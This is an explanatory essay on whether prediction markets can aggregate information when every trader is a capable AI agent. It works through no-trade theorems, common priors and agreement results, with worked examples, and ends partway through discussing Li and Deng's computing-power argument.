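# Can information markets work when every trader is a capable AI agent?

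## What an information market does and why AI traders raise a doubt

In an information market, which most people call a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts whose value depends on an uncertain event, such as an election or the outcome of a drug trial. Its main product is the price. If people who know something about the event trade on what they know, the price comes to reflect their combined knowledge, and anyone can read it. Google, Microsoft and the CIA have experimented with internal information markets, and Kalshi and Polymarket now run public ones. Dan Schwarz, who built Google's current internal market, writes in Asterisk (2026) that Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, likes the name "information markets" and calls the bettors the suppliers of the information.

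Until recently, people supplied most of the judgement in these markets. AI agents, programs that use a large language model to choose and carry out actions on their own, can now supply it too. Robinhood, an American retail trading platform, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own agents to their accounts, as the economist Spyros Galanis (2026) notes in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*. Several writers want to build markets in which agents do most or all of the trading. This may not work, because economic theory gives reasons to expect that capable traders, left to themselves, will not trade with one another.

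### Event contracts and the meaning of a price

The basic instrument is the event contract, a term the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, uses in its proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract on whether a regulator will approve a certain drug by the end of December trades at 70 cents. A trader who puts the chance of approval at 80% expects to get 80 cents for 70, so she buys. A trader who puts the chance at 60% sells, or buys the opposite "No" contract for 30 cents, which he values at 40. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the two balance, so a price of 70 cents is usually read as a 70% probability. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* interprets a 60-cent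 contract the same way, but only in liquid markets, where traders can buy and sell without moving the price much.

Even then, the price only approximates the probability. Suppose approval is 97% likely, the contract costs 94 cents and the verdict is a year away. Buying returns about 3.2% on average. If a safe bond pays 4%, nobody has a reason to push the price up to 97 cents.

Robin Hanson, an economist who did much to develop the idea of general-purpose betting markets, explained in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990) how a bank could create such contracts. The bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One pays $10 if it rains on Monday, and the other pays $10 if it does not. Exactly one of them will pay, so the bank takes no risk. The buyer keeps the coupon he wants and sells the other. If the "$10 if rain" coupon sells for $3.20, the market's estimate of the chance of rain is 32%.

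The coupon pair also shows that trading creates no money, since ten dollars go in and ten come out. In the drug example, if one trader buys "Yes" at 70 cents and another buys "No" at 30 cents, the first gains 30 cents from the second if the drug is approved and loses 70 cents to the second if it is rejected. If the exchange charges each of them a cent, together they lose two cents whatever the regulator decides. Traders as a group can profit only if someone outside the group puts money in.

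### Who trades, and who pays

The winners' money has to come from somewhere, so it matters who trades. *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish, Works in Progress, 2024) sorts the people in financial markets into savers, gamblers and "sharps". Savers want their wealth to grow, and they stay away because a market that only moves money around can't offer that. Gamblers pay for excitement and prefer bets on popular events that finish soon. Sharps are informed traders who study the question and profit when the price is wrong.

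Hedgers trade to shed a risk they already carry. A firm that would lose heavily if the drug failed might pay 35 cents for a "No" contract it thinks is worth 30, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back in claims. Both sides can be satisfied, because the seller expects a profit and the firm gets protection. Whitaker and Mazlish doubt that hedgers will fill many prediction markets, because banks have usually already built a better product. When they wrote, Kalshi's most popular contracts were on US interest rates, which traders could already bet on through futures.

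Economists use the term "noise trader" for anyone who trades for reasons other than information about the contract's value. This includes gamblers and most hedgers. Noise traders lose money on average, and their losses pay informed traders for gathering information.

Whitaker and Mazlish concluded from this that liquid markets on a wide range of important questions will not exist without subsidies, meaning money that a sponsor is prepared to lose to traders in exchange for an informative price. Their title is now out of date, since Kalshi and Polymarket handle billions of dollars a month. Their argument has held up better, because most of that money is on sport and other popular bets, where they expected gamblers to go. Schwarz found that the weekly markets Kalshi opened on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations in 2021 averaged $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, the price in one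 of them implied a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level, and they did.

### Private information and shared beliefs

A trader's private information is whatever she knows about the event that the other traders do not. Her prior is the probability she assigned to the event before she learned this information, and her posterior is the probability she assigns to it afterwards.

Suppose that Ann and Ben both start with a 50% chance that the drug wins approval. Each then reads a different confidential report. Each report points the right way 80% of the time, and the errors in one are independent of the errors in the other. Ann's report is favourable, so her posterior is 80%. If she could read Ben's report as well and it were also favourable, the probability would rise to

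(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94.

If the two reports disagreed they would cancel, and she would be back at 50%.

Ann and Ben can trade through a market maker, a party or program that always quotes a price at which it will buy or sell. Suppose it opens at 0.50. Ann buys until the price reaches 0.80, where she sees no further profit. Ben sees the price rise and knows that only a favourable report would have led Ann to buy, so he can combine her report with his own without reading it. If his is also favourable, he buys until the price reaches 0.94. If it is unfavourable, he sells until the price is back at 0.50. Either way, the price ends at the value that the two reports together support. Information aggregation, in the strict sense, is this movement of the price to the value that all the traders' private information would support if it were pooled.

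Galanis describes the same process for any number of traders and notes that it works only if they can form beliefs about what others know, and about what others know about others, well enough to interpret each trade.

Ben's inference depended on a common prior and on common knowledge. A common prior is the set of probabilities that agents share before each receives private information. Ann and Ben both began at 50% and agreed on how reliable the reports were. Otherwise, Ben could not have told whether Ann had good news or was simply an optimist. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If a manager tells two employees the same thing in separate emails, both know it, but neither knows that the other does. If she tells them together in a meeting, it becomes common knowledge. Ben has to know that Ann trades sensibly, and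 for Ann to learn anything from Ben's reply, she has to know that he knows it.

### Proposals to pool knowledge through markets

Hanson came up with what he called idea futures in the autumn of 1988, as he recalls on his *Idea Futures* page (1996). He wanted scientists to bet on disputed questions, and the press and policymakers to treat the odds as the expert consensus. One of his invented scenarios shows how such markets could fund research. A foundation wants to know the mass of the neutrino, a subatomic particle, and spends millions subsidising markets on it instead of choosing a laboratory or method to fund. The market price implies a 4% chance that the mass exceeds a certain value. A laboratory spends about $300,000 on an experiment and finds that the chance is at most 0.1%. It quietly bets against a high mass, publishes, and sells its position once the price has dropped to 0.7%, making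 $400,000.

The laboratory's profit in this story depends on the foundation's money. Hanson suggested that philanthropists pay for an automatic market maker, which would in effect give money only to traders who moved the price towards the final verdict. He later called this subsidy an "information prize". Hanson answered the complaint that betting is a useless zero-sum game by arguing that it lets people reduce risk and produces informative prices, which are useful to people who never bet.

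Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, applied the idea to AI in November 2024 under the name "info finance". Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) reproduces his central passage, which is about "millions of mini-markets" on decisions that each matter little. He argued that such markets fail today because no skilled person will do a detailed analysis for a few hundred dollars of profit, and because small questions attract too few naive traders for skilled ones to profit from. He thought AI agents could make even a market with $10 of trading informative.

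Cheap agents help with the first obstacle but not the second, since a capable agent is no more naive than a capable person. For the second, Buterin relied on subsidies, which he expected to be very affordable per question. *From prediction markets to info finance* describes one use of subsidised markets, which he credited to Hanson. A community has a trusted but slow and expensive way of judging disputes. For each case, it opens a small subsidised market on what the verdict would be. It runs the expensive procedure in perhaps one case in ten thousand and pays the traders in that case according to the result. Buterin expected people and AI agents to trade side by side in many such markets.

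Computer scientists have for some years also built "artificial prediction markets" with no human traders. The traders are programs that follow fixed rules or simple learning algorithms and use no language model. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) traces these markets back to designs in which each agent consisted of a budget and a betting rule, and training adjusted the budgets according to how accurately the agents predicted. Spartan Group has described a similar prototype, Simmer, in which AI agents with different styles of reasoning trade only against each other, and the price becomes the forecast.

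The largest working example is probably Olas Predict, which runs on the Gnosis Chain blockchain. Gnosis brought in AI agents because too few people would trade on niche subjects, according to Olas (2024), which supplies the agents. Some agents open and fund markets, others sell probability estimates, others trade on those estimates and others settle the results. By January 2026 the wider system had processed more than 13 million transactions, 10 million of them between agents, by Olas's count in *Prediction Trader is Now Omenstrat* (2026). Agents will therefore trade in volume, but the people who run the trading agents can also earn staking rewards, which are payments in the network's own token that come from outside the market. Their agents may therefore have a reason to trade even when the bets lose money.

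*AI safety via market making* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) applies the market structure to AI safety. One model predicts what a person will eventually think about a question, and a second model, acting as a trader, earns reward for arguments that move the person away from that prediction. Once the predictions stop changing, they should match what the person would think after hearing all the relevant arguments.

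### The doubt

In a market without a sponsor, another trader has to take the other side of every bet. Suppose Ann and Ben trade without the market maker, and Ann offers Ben 60 cents for the contract. Ben knows that she would make this offer only if her report was favourable. If his own report is favourable too, the contract is worth 94 cents and he refuses. If his is unfavourable, it is worth 50 cents and he sells. Ann can work out in advance that Ben will sell for 60 cents only when the contract is worth 50, so she does not make the offer. No other price works, because above 50 cents Ann loses on average and below 50 cents Ben refuses. Hanson made the same point informally when he advised readers to decline a stranger's odd wager because the offer is itself information, and the no-trade theorems of the 1970s and 1980s make it precise. A gambler might sell to Ann for fun, but a capable agent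 told to make money will not. If every trader is capable and knows that the others are, it is hard to see who would take the other side of her bet.

Real agents may fall short of Ann and Ben, and real markets may have sponsors, so the argument does not settle whether capable AI agents will trade with one another, or under what arrangements. Even if they do trade, the price may not be informative, because agents could trade often for bad reasons, or trade well while withholding part of what they know.

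Even an informative price might not justify the market. A market pays people for knowledge they would otherwise keep to themselves, but someone who owns fifty agents can ask each for a probability and take the median, without paying a subsidy or needing anyone to trade against. Schwarz, whose company sells AI forecasts and so has a stake in the answer, raises the possibility that AI forecasters will make prediction markets obsolete as a source of forecasts. Is the market's price any better than the agents' median?

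## What the no-trade theorems prove

In the example with two traders and two reports, Ann and Ben could find no price at which both would trade. Between 1976 and 1982, economists proved that, under certain conditions, the same is true for any number of traders, any kind of private information and any trading procedure. A market in which people profitably bet on private information must therefore fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

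### Aumann's agreement theorem

The no-trade theorems build on a theorem about beliefs. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two people have quite different evidence.

The proof starts with the set of all states of the world that the common knowledge leaves open. Ann's information divides this set into groups, and because her posterior is common knowledge, it must be the same number, q, in every group. The event's probability over the whole set is an average of its probabilities in the groups, so it is also q. Ben's information divides the set into different groups, but by the same argument the event's probability over the whole set equals his posterior, r. Because Ann and Ben share a prior, these two probabilities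 are the same, so q equals r.

Aumann's example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. Two people each toss it once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. They put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and 1/3. Once they share these numbers, each can work out the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. If each may have tossed several times, neither can tell how much evidence the other's number is based on, because three heads and a tail also give 2/3. One exchange may then not be enough, but if they keep announcing their revised probabilities, they end up at the same one.

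The theorem requires more than each person knowing the other's posterior. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, where the event happens in states 1 and 4. Ann can tell only whether the state is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4, so her posterior is always 1/2. Ben can tell only whether the state is 4, so his posterior is 1 in state 4 and 1/3 in the others. In state 1, each knows the other's posterior, yet the two posteriors differ. This is possible because Ben cannot rule out state 3, where Ann would not know whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1.

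The proof also uses premises that the theorem doesn't state. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four, including common knowledge of which prior the two people share and common knowledge that both update it in the standard way. Two people who have the same prior but don't know it can keep disagreeing.

### A bet that looks good to both sides

Suppose Ann's report is still right 80% of the time, but Ben's only 70%, with independent errors as before. Ann's is favourable and Ben's is unfavourable, so from a shared prior of 50%, her estimate rises to 80% and his falls to 30%. Someone suggests that Ann buy the $1 contract from Ben at 55 cents. Each expects to make 25 cents. But the contract only moves money between them, so their expectations can't both be right.

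Ben can find out what. With an unfavourable report Ann would put the chance at 20% and would not pay 55 cents, so her report must be favourable. The odds start at 1 to 1. Her report multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and his multiplies them by 0.3/0.7 = 3/7. That makes 12 to 7, or

12 / (12 + 7) ≈ 0.63.

Ben would lose about 8 cents on average by selling at 55 cents, so he declines. Ann reasons in the same way that Ben would sell at 55 only if his report were unfavourable, and she also arrives at 0.63. She would still buy at 55, but he won't sell at that price, and she won't pay more than 63. At 63 cents neither expects to gain, so a small fee or a slight dislike of risk is enough to stop the trade.

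Ben could have seen this before he read his report. Ann gets a favourable report and Ben an unfavourable one 19% of the time. If his policy is to sell at 55 cents in that case, he loses about 1.5 cents per contract on offer, averaged over all cases, and Ann gains the same amount. So the policy is bad from the outset, however it looks once the reports are in.

### Milgrom and Stokey's theorem

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, turned this backward look into a general proof. They separate the events that affect people's wealth or tastes, such as the drug's approval, from the signals, such as the reports, that matter only as evidence about those events. Their assumptions are:

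- No trader likes risk for its own sake.
- Before any signals arrive, the traders have already made every exchange, contingent on the outcome, that would help one of them without hurting another. Economists call such a position Pareto-optimal.
- The traders have "concordant" beliefs: they agree on how likely each signal is if the drug wins approval and how likely it is if it does not. This is weaker than a common prior, because they may still disagree about the chance of approval itself.
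- At the time of a trade, it is common knowledge that the amounts balance and that every trader finds the trade at least as good as staying out.

Under these assumptions, every trader is indifferent between trading and not trading. If all of them are strictly risk-averse, they don't trade.

The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that, after the signals arrive, it is common knowledge that everyone accepts a certain trade, and that Ann strictly expects to gain from it.
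2. Collect all the states that the common knowledge leaves open into a set R. In every state in R, each trader must expect the trade to leave her at least as well off, because otherwise its acceptability would not be common knowledge.
3. Go back to the time before the signals, and consider the plan "make this trade if the state is in R, and otherwise do nothing". The plan is workable, since every trader will know whether the state is in R.
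4. Value the plan at that earlier time. Each trader expects no loss inside R, whatever her signal, and nothing changes outside it. Averaged over everything, nobody loses and Ann gains.
5. The payments in the plan may depend on the signals as well as the outcome. Replace them with their average for each outcome. Because beliefs are concordant, the traders agree on these averages, so the amounts still balance, and people who do not like risk are no worse off with an average than with a gamble around it.
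6. The result is an exchange, contingent only on the outcome, that would have helped Ann and hurt nobody before the signals arrived. By assumption no such exchange was left, so the supposed trade cannot exist.

If all traders are indifferent between trading and not trading but strictly dislike risk, they would all prefer half of the trade to either all or none of it, which gives the same contradiction. The argument does not depend on how people trade, so it covers exchanges, auctions and bargaining. The economist Milton Harris called the result the Groucho Marx Theorem, after the comedian who said he would not join a club that would have him as a member.

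### Tirole on speculation

The economist Jean Tirole reached a similar conclusion in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations* (1982). He studied a "purely speculative" market, where the traders' gains sum to zero and nobody holds a position that the contract could insure. The traders share a prior, and each knows how the price depends on everyone's signals and draws the right inference from the price. In equilibrium, risk-averse traders do not trade, while risk-neutral traders may trade but expect no gain.

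Anyone can stay out of the market, so each trader who takes part must expect a gain of at least zero, whatever her signal. Her expected gain is therefore still at least zero when averaged over all the signals consistent with the price. But the traders' gains sum to zero, so each trader's average expected gain must be exactly zero. Tirole's example is a seminar speaker who offers to bet that his proposition is true. Only listeners who have a counter-example in mind will accept, so he should not make the offer. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* compares these results and explains that ruling out trade requires either equilibrium, as in Tirole's model, or common knowledge that everyone prefers the trade, as in Milgrom and Stokey's.

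Tirole examined whether traders might still speculate in the hope of reselling at a higher price. Suppose two traders pass a share back and forth at $2, $3, $5, $9 and so on, although its future dividends are worth only $1 today. Each purchase makes sense if the next sale goes through. However, the first seller can stop after one sale and keep $2, and the other trader can sell once and at least break even. Together they would expect at least $2 from a share worth $1, so at least one trader's plan must fail. Tirole showed that with a finite number of traders who plan over the whole future, the price equals the expected value of the dividends. Event contracts are simpler because they have a settlement date. Nobody can resell after the last trading day, so the price that day is the expected payout, and the same reasoning works backwards to the first day.

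### What brings trade back

Suppose there are no reports and no common prior. Ann starts at 70%, Ben starts at 30%, and each thinks the other is mistaken. At a price of 50 cents, both expect to make 20 cents, and neither learns anything from the other's willingness to trade. They trade because they disagree, which may have little to do with what either of them knows. *Disagreement, Information, and Trade* shows that in zero-sum markets of this kind, the direction of trade follows the traders' disagreement, not their private information.

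Disagreement about the event gives Ann and Ben only one round of betting. Once they have bet as much as they want to, Milgrom and Stokey's theorem applies, and new reports cause no further trade as long as they agree about what the reports mean. But if Ben thinks Ann's report is worthless, he stays at 30% however eager she is to trade. She still takes account of his report and values the contract at 63 cents, so at a price of 55 cents she expects to make 8 cents and he expects to make 25. Even public news can cause trade between people who interpret it differently. In an example from *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025), Alice and Bob have identical holdings and tastes, so they have nothing to insure, but they process a complicated piece of public information differently and afterwards both prefer to bet.

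There is also a converse. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) describes a class of results in which, with finitely many states, a common prior exists if and only if there is no bet from which every trader always expects to gain. Hellman and Pintér trace these results to Stephen Morris, who published his version in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (1994). Whether such a bet exists depends on whether the traders' posteriors could have come from one prior. Hellman and Pintér give an example of two people with different priors who will not bet, because their information leads them to exactly the posteriors that a shared prior would have produced. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar no-trade condition to work out which combinations of posteriors are possible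 for people who share a prior.

**No gains from hedging.** A hedger, such as the firm that insures itself against the drug's failure, knowingly overpays for its contract, so the first step of Tirole's arithmetic fails. It also fails for people who enjoy risk. The hedger's willingness to trade is weaker evidence of bad news than Ben's, because the hedger would want the contract even if it knew nothing.

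**Common knowledge of rationality.** Milgrom and Stokey have an example that shows how much reasoning the theorem demands. One trader, the backer, wins a dollar from another, the doubter, if an event happens, and pays a dollar if it does not. There are five possible signals, with these joint probabilities:

| Signal | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
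| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The backer cannot tell signal 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. The doubter cannot tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose the signal is 3. The backer thinks it is 3 or 4 and gives the event a 2/3 chance. The doubter thinks it is 2 or 3 and gives it a 1/3 chance. If both are naive, they bet.

They also bet if each thinks one step ahead. The backer works out that the doubter would accept on both signal 3 and signal 4, so he learns nothing from acceptance. They stop betting only if they reason further. On signal 1, the doubter knows the signal and knows the event is 80% likely, so he refuses. A backer who sees "1 or 2" should therefore take an acceptance to mean signal 2, where the event is only 25% likely, and refuse as well. By the same logic, a doubter who sees "4 or 5" refuses. Now the backer who sees "3 or 4" knows that the doubter will accept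 only on signal 3, where the chances are even and the backer expects no gain.

Trade therefore becomes possible again if the traders stop a step or two short of completing the reasoning, or if each doubts that the other will finish it. Economists have run laboratory experiments to test how many steps people complete, and *Will AI Trade?* (2025) covers traders with limited computing power.

The no-trade theorems assume there are no noise traders. *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) describes these agents as having a "theoretical existence", but they have a large effect in models. Suppose Ann, with her favourable report, offers to buy at 70 cents on an anonymous exchange. Half the time the person who sees her offer is a gambler who sells for fun, and half the time it is Ben. She expects to make 10 cents from the gambler. Ben sells only if his report is unfavourable, which happens 38% of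 the time when hers is favourable, and then she overpays by about 7 cents. On average she makes nearly 4 cents per offer. Ben also gains whenever he sells, and the gambler pays for both of them. Ann and Ben now trade with each other, which they would never do if they knew they were the only traders.

All of these proofs assume that no outside money enters the market, so the traders' gains sum to zero or less. A sponsor who is willing to lose money breaks this assumption, even if nobody is foolish, biased or in need of insurance.

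### Contracts whose value someone can verify

Different priors do not always make trade possible. Galanis (2025), in *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, allows any priors and studies what the traders can find out. In the simplest case, everyone knows that one particular trader always knows what the contract will pay, so nobody else should accept an offer to buy or sell, whatever their priors.

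Galanis's main theorem needs much weaker conditions. Common-knowledge trade occurs when the traders' expected values for a contract are common knowledge and differ. Galanis calls a contract threshold verifiable if some trader would know in one possible state that its value is below some threshold, and in another that it is above. He proves that this condition rules out common-knowledge trade whatever the traders' priors. He also proves that if a contract is not threshold verifiable and pays a different amount in each state, some set of priors allows such trade. The condition rules out trade because this trader's expected value must differ between the two states whatever his prior, and the others cannot tell which state they are in, so his valuation cannot be common knowledge. For a contract that pays $1 or nothing, it is enough that some trader would know the outcome for certain in a state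 nobody can rule out.

Traders can still trade with each other even when they could work out a contract's value by pooling what they know. In one of Galanis's examples, the contract pays either +1 or −1, and two traders' combined information always reveals which. Because the traders have different priors, one expects a payoff of −1/3 and the other +1/3 in every state, so they trade.

The result is narrower than it sounds, for two reasons. First, verifiability can disappear as people learn. Galanis adds a fifth state to the example, in which the contract pays 5 and the first trader knows it. At the start there can be no common-knowledge trade. But once the first trader announces any value other than 5, the second can rule out the fifth state, and they are back in the original example, where they disagree permanently. Second, the theorem only rules out trades in which the traders' exact valuations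 are common knowledge, and people can trade without that. Suppose Ann sometimes knows for certain that the drug will be approved and otherwise puts the chance at 80%, while Ben always puts it at 30%. Ben cannot know whether Ann's valuation is 80 cents or a dollar, so there is no common-knowledge trade in Galanis's sense. Yet both will accept a price of 50 cents in every state, and both know this.

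### Informative prices without trade

Milgrom and Stokey proved that a market of rational traders can still be useful as a source of information. If the market is open both before and after the signals arrive, there is always an equilibrium in which the new prices reveal everything the traders jointly know, even though nobody trades.

The new price of a claim on each outcome is proportional to its old price times the probability of the pooled signals given that outcome. For Ann and Ben, "Yes" and "No" both start at 50 cents. The probability of a favourable report for her and an unfavourable one for him is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 if the drug wins approval and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 if it does not. The new prices are therefore in the ratio 0.24 to 0.14, or about 63 cents and 37 cents. At those prices neither wants to trade, and anyone can see the pooled estimate in the market price.

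The information is in the change in price rather than its level. If "Yes" had started at 60 cents because hedgers overpaid for it, the same two reports would still multiply the odds by 12/7, taking the price to 72 cents. Someone who knows nothing about the traders' wealth, tastes or priors can read the reports from that change. Milgrom and Stokey also show that in any equilibrium, even one that reveals less, the price change "swamps" each trader's own signal. Once Ann had seen the price move, she could forget her report and her posterior would be the same.

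An informative price is possible here but not guaranteed. In an example of Tirole's, two traders each see one coin toss, and a share pays a dividend only if the tosses differ. Neither toss alone is evidence about the dividend. In one equilibrium, the price never moves and the traders learn nothing, even though the two tosses together determine the dividend.

A harder problem is how the price gets to 63 cents. The theorem describes equilibrium prices but not how the market reaches them. Milgrom and Stokey asked how information gets into prices if informed traders do not trade. They called the question disturbing and thought that only a model of how prices form could answer it. A market with little trading may therefore have an accurate price, but someone has to move the price to that level.

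### Why anyone would pay to learn

So far the reports have been free. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) considers reports that cost money. If the price reveals everything that informed traders know, a trader who pays for a report does no better than one who reads the price for free, so nobody pays. But if nobody pays, the price contains no information, and a trader can profit by buying a report. Neither situation can last, so the market has no equilibrium.

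They escape the paradox by adding noise. In their model traders can pay a cost c to observe part of an asset's future return, and everyone else sees only the price. The supply of the asset varies at random, so a high price may mean good news or just a short supply. The informed traders keep part of their advantage, and people buy information until the advantage is just worth what it costs. When some traders but not all are informed, the result is

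1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n,

where ρ² is the share of the variation in the informed traders' knowledge that the price captures, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the quality of the information, meaning the variance of the part of the return they can observe divided by the variance of the part they can't. With n = 1 and ac = 0.05, the price captures about 89% of what the informed traders know. Halving the cost raises that to about 95%.

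The amount of noise does not appear in the formula because its two effects cancel exactly in this model. More noise makes the price harder to read, but it also makes information more profitable, so more traders buy it. The exact cancellation depends on particular assumptions about risk preferences and normally distributed returns, and Grossman and Stiglitz say they could not prove their wider conjectures in general. The basic conflict does not depend on those assumptions, because traders who pay for information always have to earn the money back from someone, and a more informative price leaves them less to earn.

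The model also predicts little trading when information is so expensive that hardly anyone buys it or so cheap that almost everyone does, because in both cases traders have nearly the same beliefs. Running a market has a fixed cost, so Grossman and Stiglitz expect that as noise disappears, a competitive market will close for lack of trade before its price becomes perfectly informative.

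## Whether AI agents meet the theorems' conditions

The no-trade theorems assume that traders share a prior, update it correctly, and know this about one another. People are far from meeting these conditions, but AI agents may come closer, partly because of how developers make them.

### A shared starting point

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that a common prior among people would be astonishing, since nothing in physics, evolutionary biology or neuroscience predicts one. AI agents have an obvious way to get one, because a developer can run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same weights (the numbers that store what the model learned in training). Two copies with the same prompt therefore start from nearly the same beliefs, and if each then reads a different confidential report, they resemble Ann and Ben. Similarly, *Decentralized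 Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) treats copies of one model with different private context as agents with a common prior, and different models as agents whose beliefs may differ.

Identical weights don't guarantee a usable prior, though, because a prior has to be one consistent set of probabilities. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models for the chances of related future events and looked for Dutch books, sets of bets at the model's own prices that lose money whatever happens. When they put each question in a separate chat, the answers were often inconsistent. Suppose one copy, asked whether the drug will win approval, answers 60%, and another, asked whether it will fail to win approval, answers 50%. With "Yes" at 55 cents and "No" at 45, the first copy buys "Yes" and the second buys "No", each expecting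 to make 5 cents. They bet because the questions were worded differently, even though they have the same weights and no private information.

The evidence on belief updating is better. Filbry and colleagues invented proteins and experiments so that models couldn't rely on memory, then compared the models' beliefs with the correct posteriors. Models that answered straight away broke Bayes' rule. Recent models that reasoned first computed the posteriors exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could run code, they also came close in cases with no exact formula. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that, among models without such reasoning, larger and more capable ones updated more coherently. So as a model becomes more capable, copies of it should have less reason to trade with one another. However, the protein tests gave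 models the prior and the rules linking evidence to hypotheses, while an agent reading a regulatory filing has to work out both itself.

Agents can have different priors because their developers trained them differently or because an owner told one to act as a sceptic. *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors* (2025) points out that even agents with the same prior might end up with incompatible beliefs if they update by different rules. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), where pairs of agents worked together on a grid, pairs running the same model disagreed less often than mixed pairs. When they did disagree, they were as likely as mixed pairs of similar strength to be arguing about strategy or about what they were referring to.

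The agents also have to know that they share a prior. Someone who runs fifty copies of a model can tell each one who the others are. But on an open exchange, an agent can't see which model placed an order or what its prompt contains, so it can't tell whether the order reflects private information, a different prior or a misreading of the question.

### The work of reaching agreement

The two people in Aumann's coin example reached the same probability by taking turns announcing and revising their estimates. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that this process always ends in agreement if the two people share a prior and each can distinguish only finitely many situations.

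Announced probabilities can carry a surprising amount of information. In an example adapted from *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023), Ann and Ben both begin by announcing a 25% chance that a drug will be approved. Ann thinks there is a two-in-three chance that Ben has conclusive evidence of failure, and that if he doesn't, approval is 75% likely. Ben would have said 0% if he had such evidence, so his 25% rules it out and she moves to 75%. Ben had seen a similar chance that his own number would let Ann conclude that the drug would fail. Her 75% rules that out, and he moves to 75% too.

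Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that almost any finite series of stated opinions could be the start of a rational exchange. The exception is a series in which one person claims certainty and the other does not immediately agree. They also showed in 1982 that two people can repeat the same conflicting opinions any number of times and then suddenly agree. So if two agents stay at 30% and 70% for a while, an observer can't conclude that either is irrational or that their priors differ.

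Agreement doesn't always pool the information, as in Tirole's example with two coin tosses. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong gives a version in which Alice and Bob each roll a die in private and estimate the chance that the numbers match. If the dice are fair, both say one in six whatever they rolled. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare. If the dice are slightly uneven, each roll leads to a slightly different estimate, which reveals the roll. But the estimates in the review's version run from 16.4% to 17.0%, so an agent that rounds to the nearest whole per cent loses most of that information.

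Aaronson asked how long such a conversation must last. He had expected the length to explain why honest people disagree, and he found that it doesn't. Say that two agents agree if their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Agents with a common prior need at most

1 / (δε²)

messages, however much each of them knows. To come within 10 percentage points of each other 90% of the time, they need at most 1,000.

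The proof tracks the average squared estimate over all the situations the prior allows. Better-informed estimates lie closer to 0 or 1 on average, so this average rises as the agents learn. As long as they disagree by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average by more than δε². The average can't exceed 1, so that level of disagreement must end within 1/(δε²) messages.

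Aaronson then shortened the messages. He imagined a bystander, Charlie, who shares the prior and hears every message but has no private information. Alice now says only "high", "low" or "medium", depending on how her estimate compares with Charlie's, and Bob does the same. This increases the number of messages by at most a constant factor. Charlie's estimate is much like a market price, and the three messages are like buying, selling and holding.

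Interpreting the messages is harder, because each agent has to consider what the other might know, what the other would have said in each case, and so on back through the conversation. Aaronson gave a procedure that does this by sampling possible situations, and the number of steps doesn't depend on how much the agents know. But even if the agents only want to be within 50 points of each other half the time, his bound exceeds 2^36,864 sampling steps. This is a worst-case figure for one procedure, which Aaronson expected others to improve, so it doesn't prove that agreement takes a lot of computation.

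*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) gives a reason for optimism because it proves the same bounds for agents that satisfy only certain calibration conditions, which efficient algorithms can guarantee. Roughly, an agent is calibrated if events it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time.

A common prior matters more. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), agents with different priors first have to construct a shared one. In the worst case, the number of messages this takes grows with the square of the number of agents and with the number of possible states. Copies of one model can skip this stage, but they may still agree on a bad estimate. Aaronson's bound does not cover accuracy, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists the question of when the agreed estimate is approximately correct as open.

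### A claim that equal computing power causes trade

In *Will AI Trade?*, Hanyu Li and Xiaotie Deng argue that limited computing power can itself cause trade, even between agents with the same beliefs. They start with a game in which two players each move once and have no private information. In the "unfolded" version, each player commits at the outset to an endless sequence of moves and receives the long-run average payoff.

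A program with finite memory must eventually repeat itself, so every sequence of moves it plays ends in a block that repeats forever. Li and Deng define a player's level of rationality as the length of that block, so a player at level 10 must use a block of exactly 10 moves. They let both players' levels grow without limit while the gap between them becomes negligible relative to the levels themselves, as with rival AI systems that improve together. The players reach an equilibrium if the most either could gain by switching to another sequence shrinks to zero as the levels grow.

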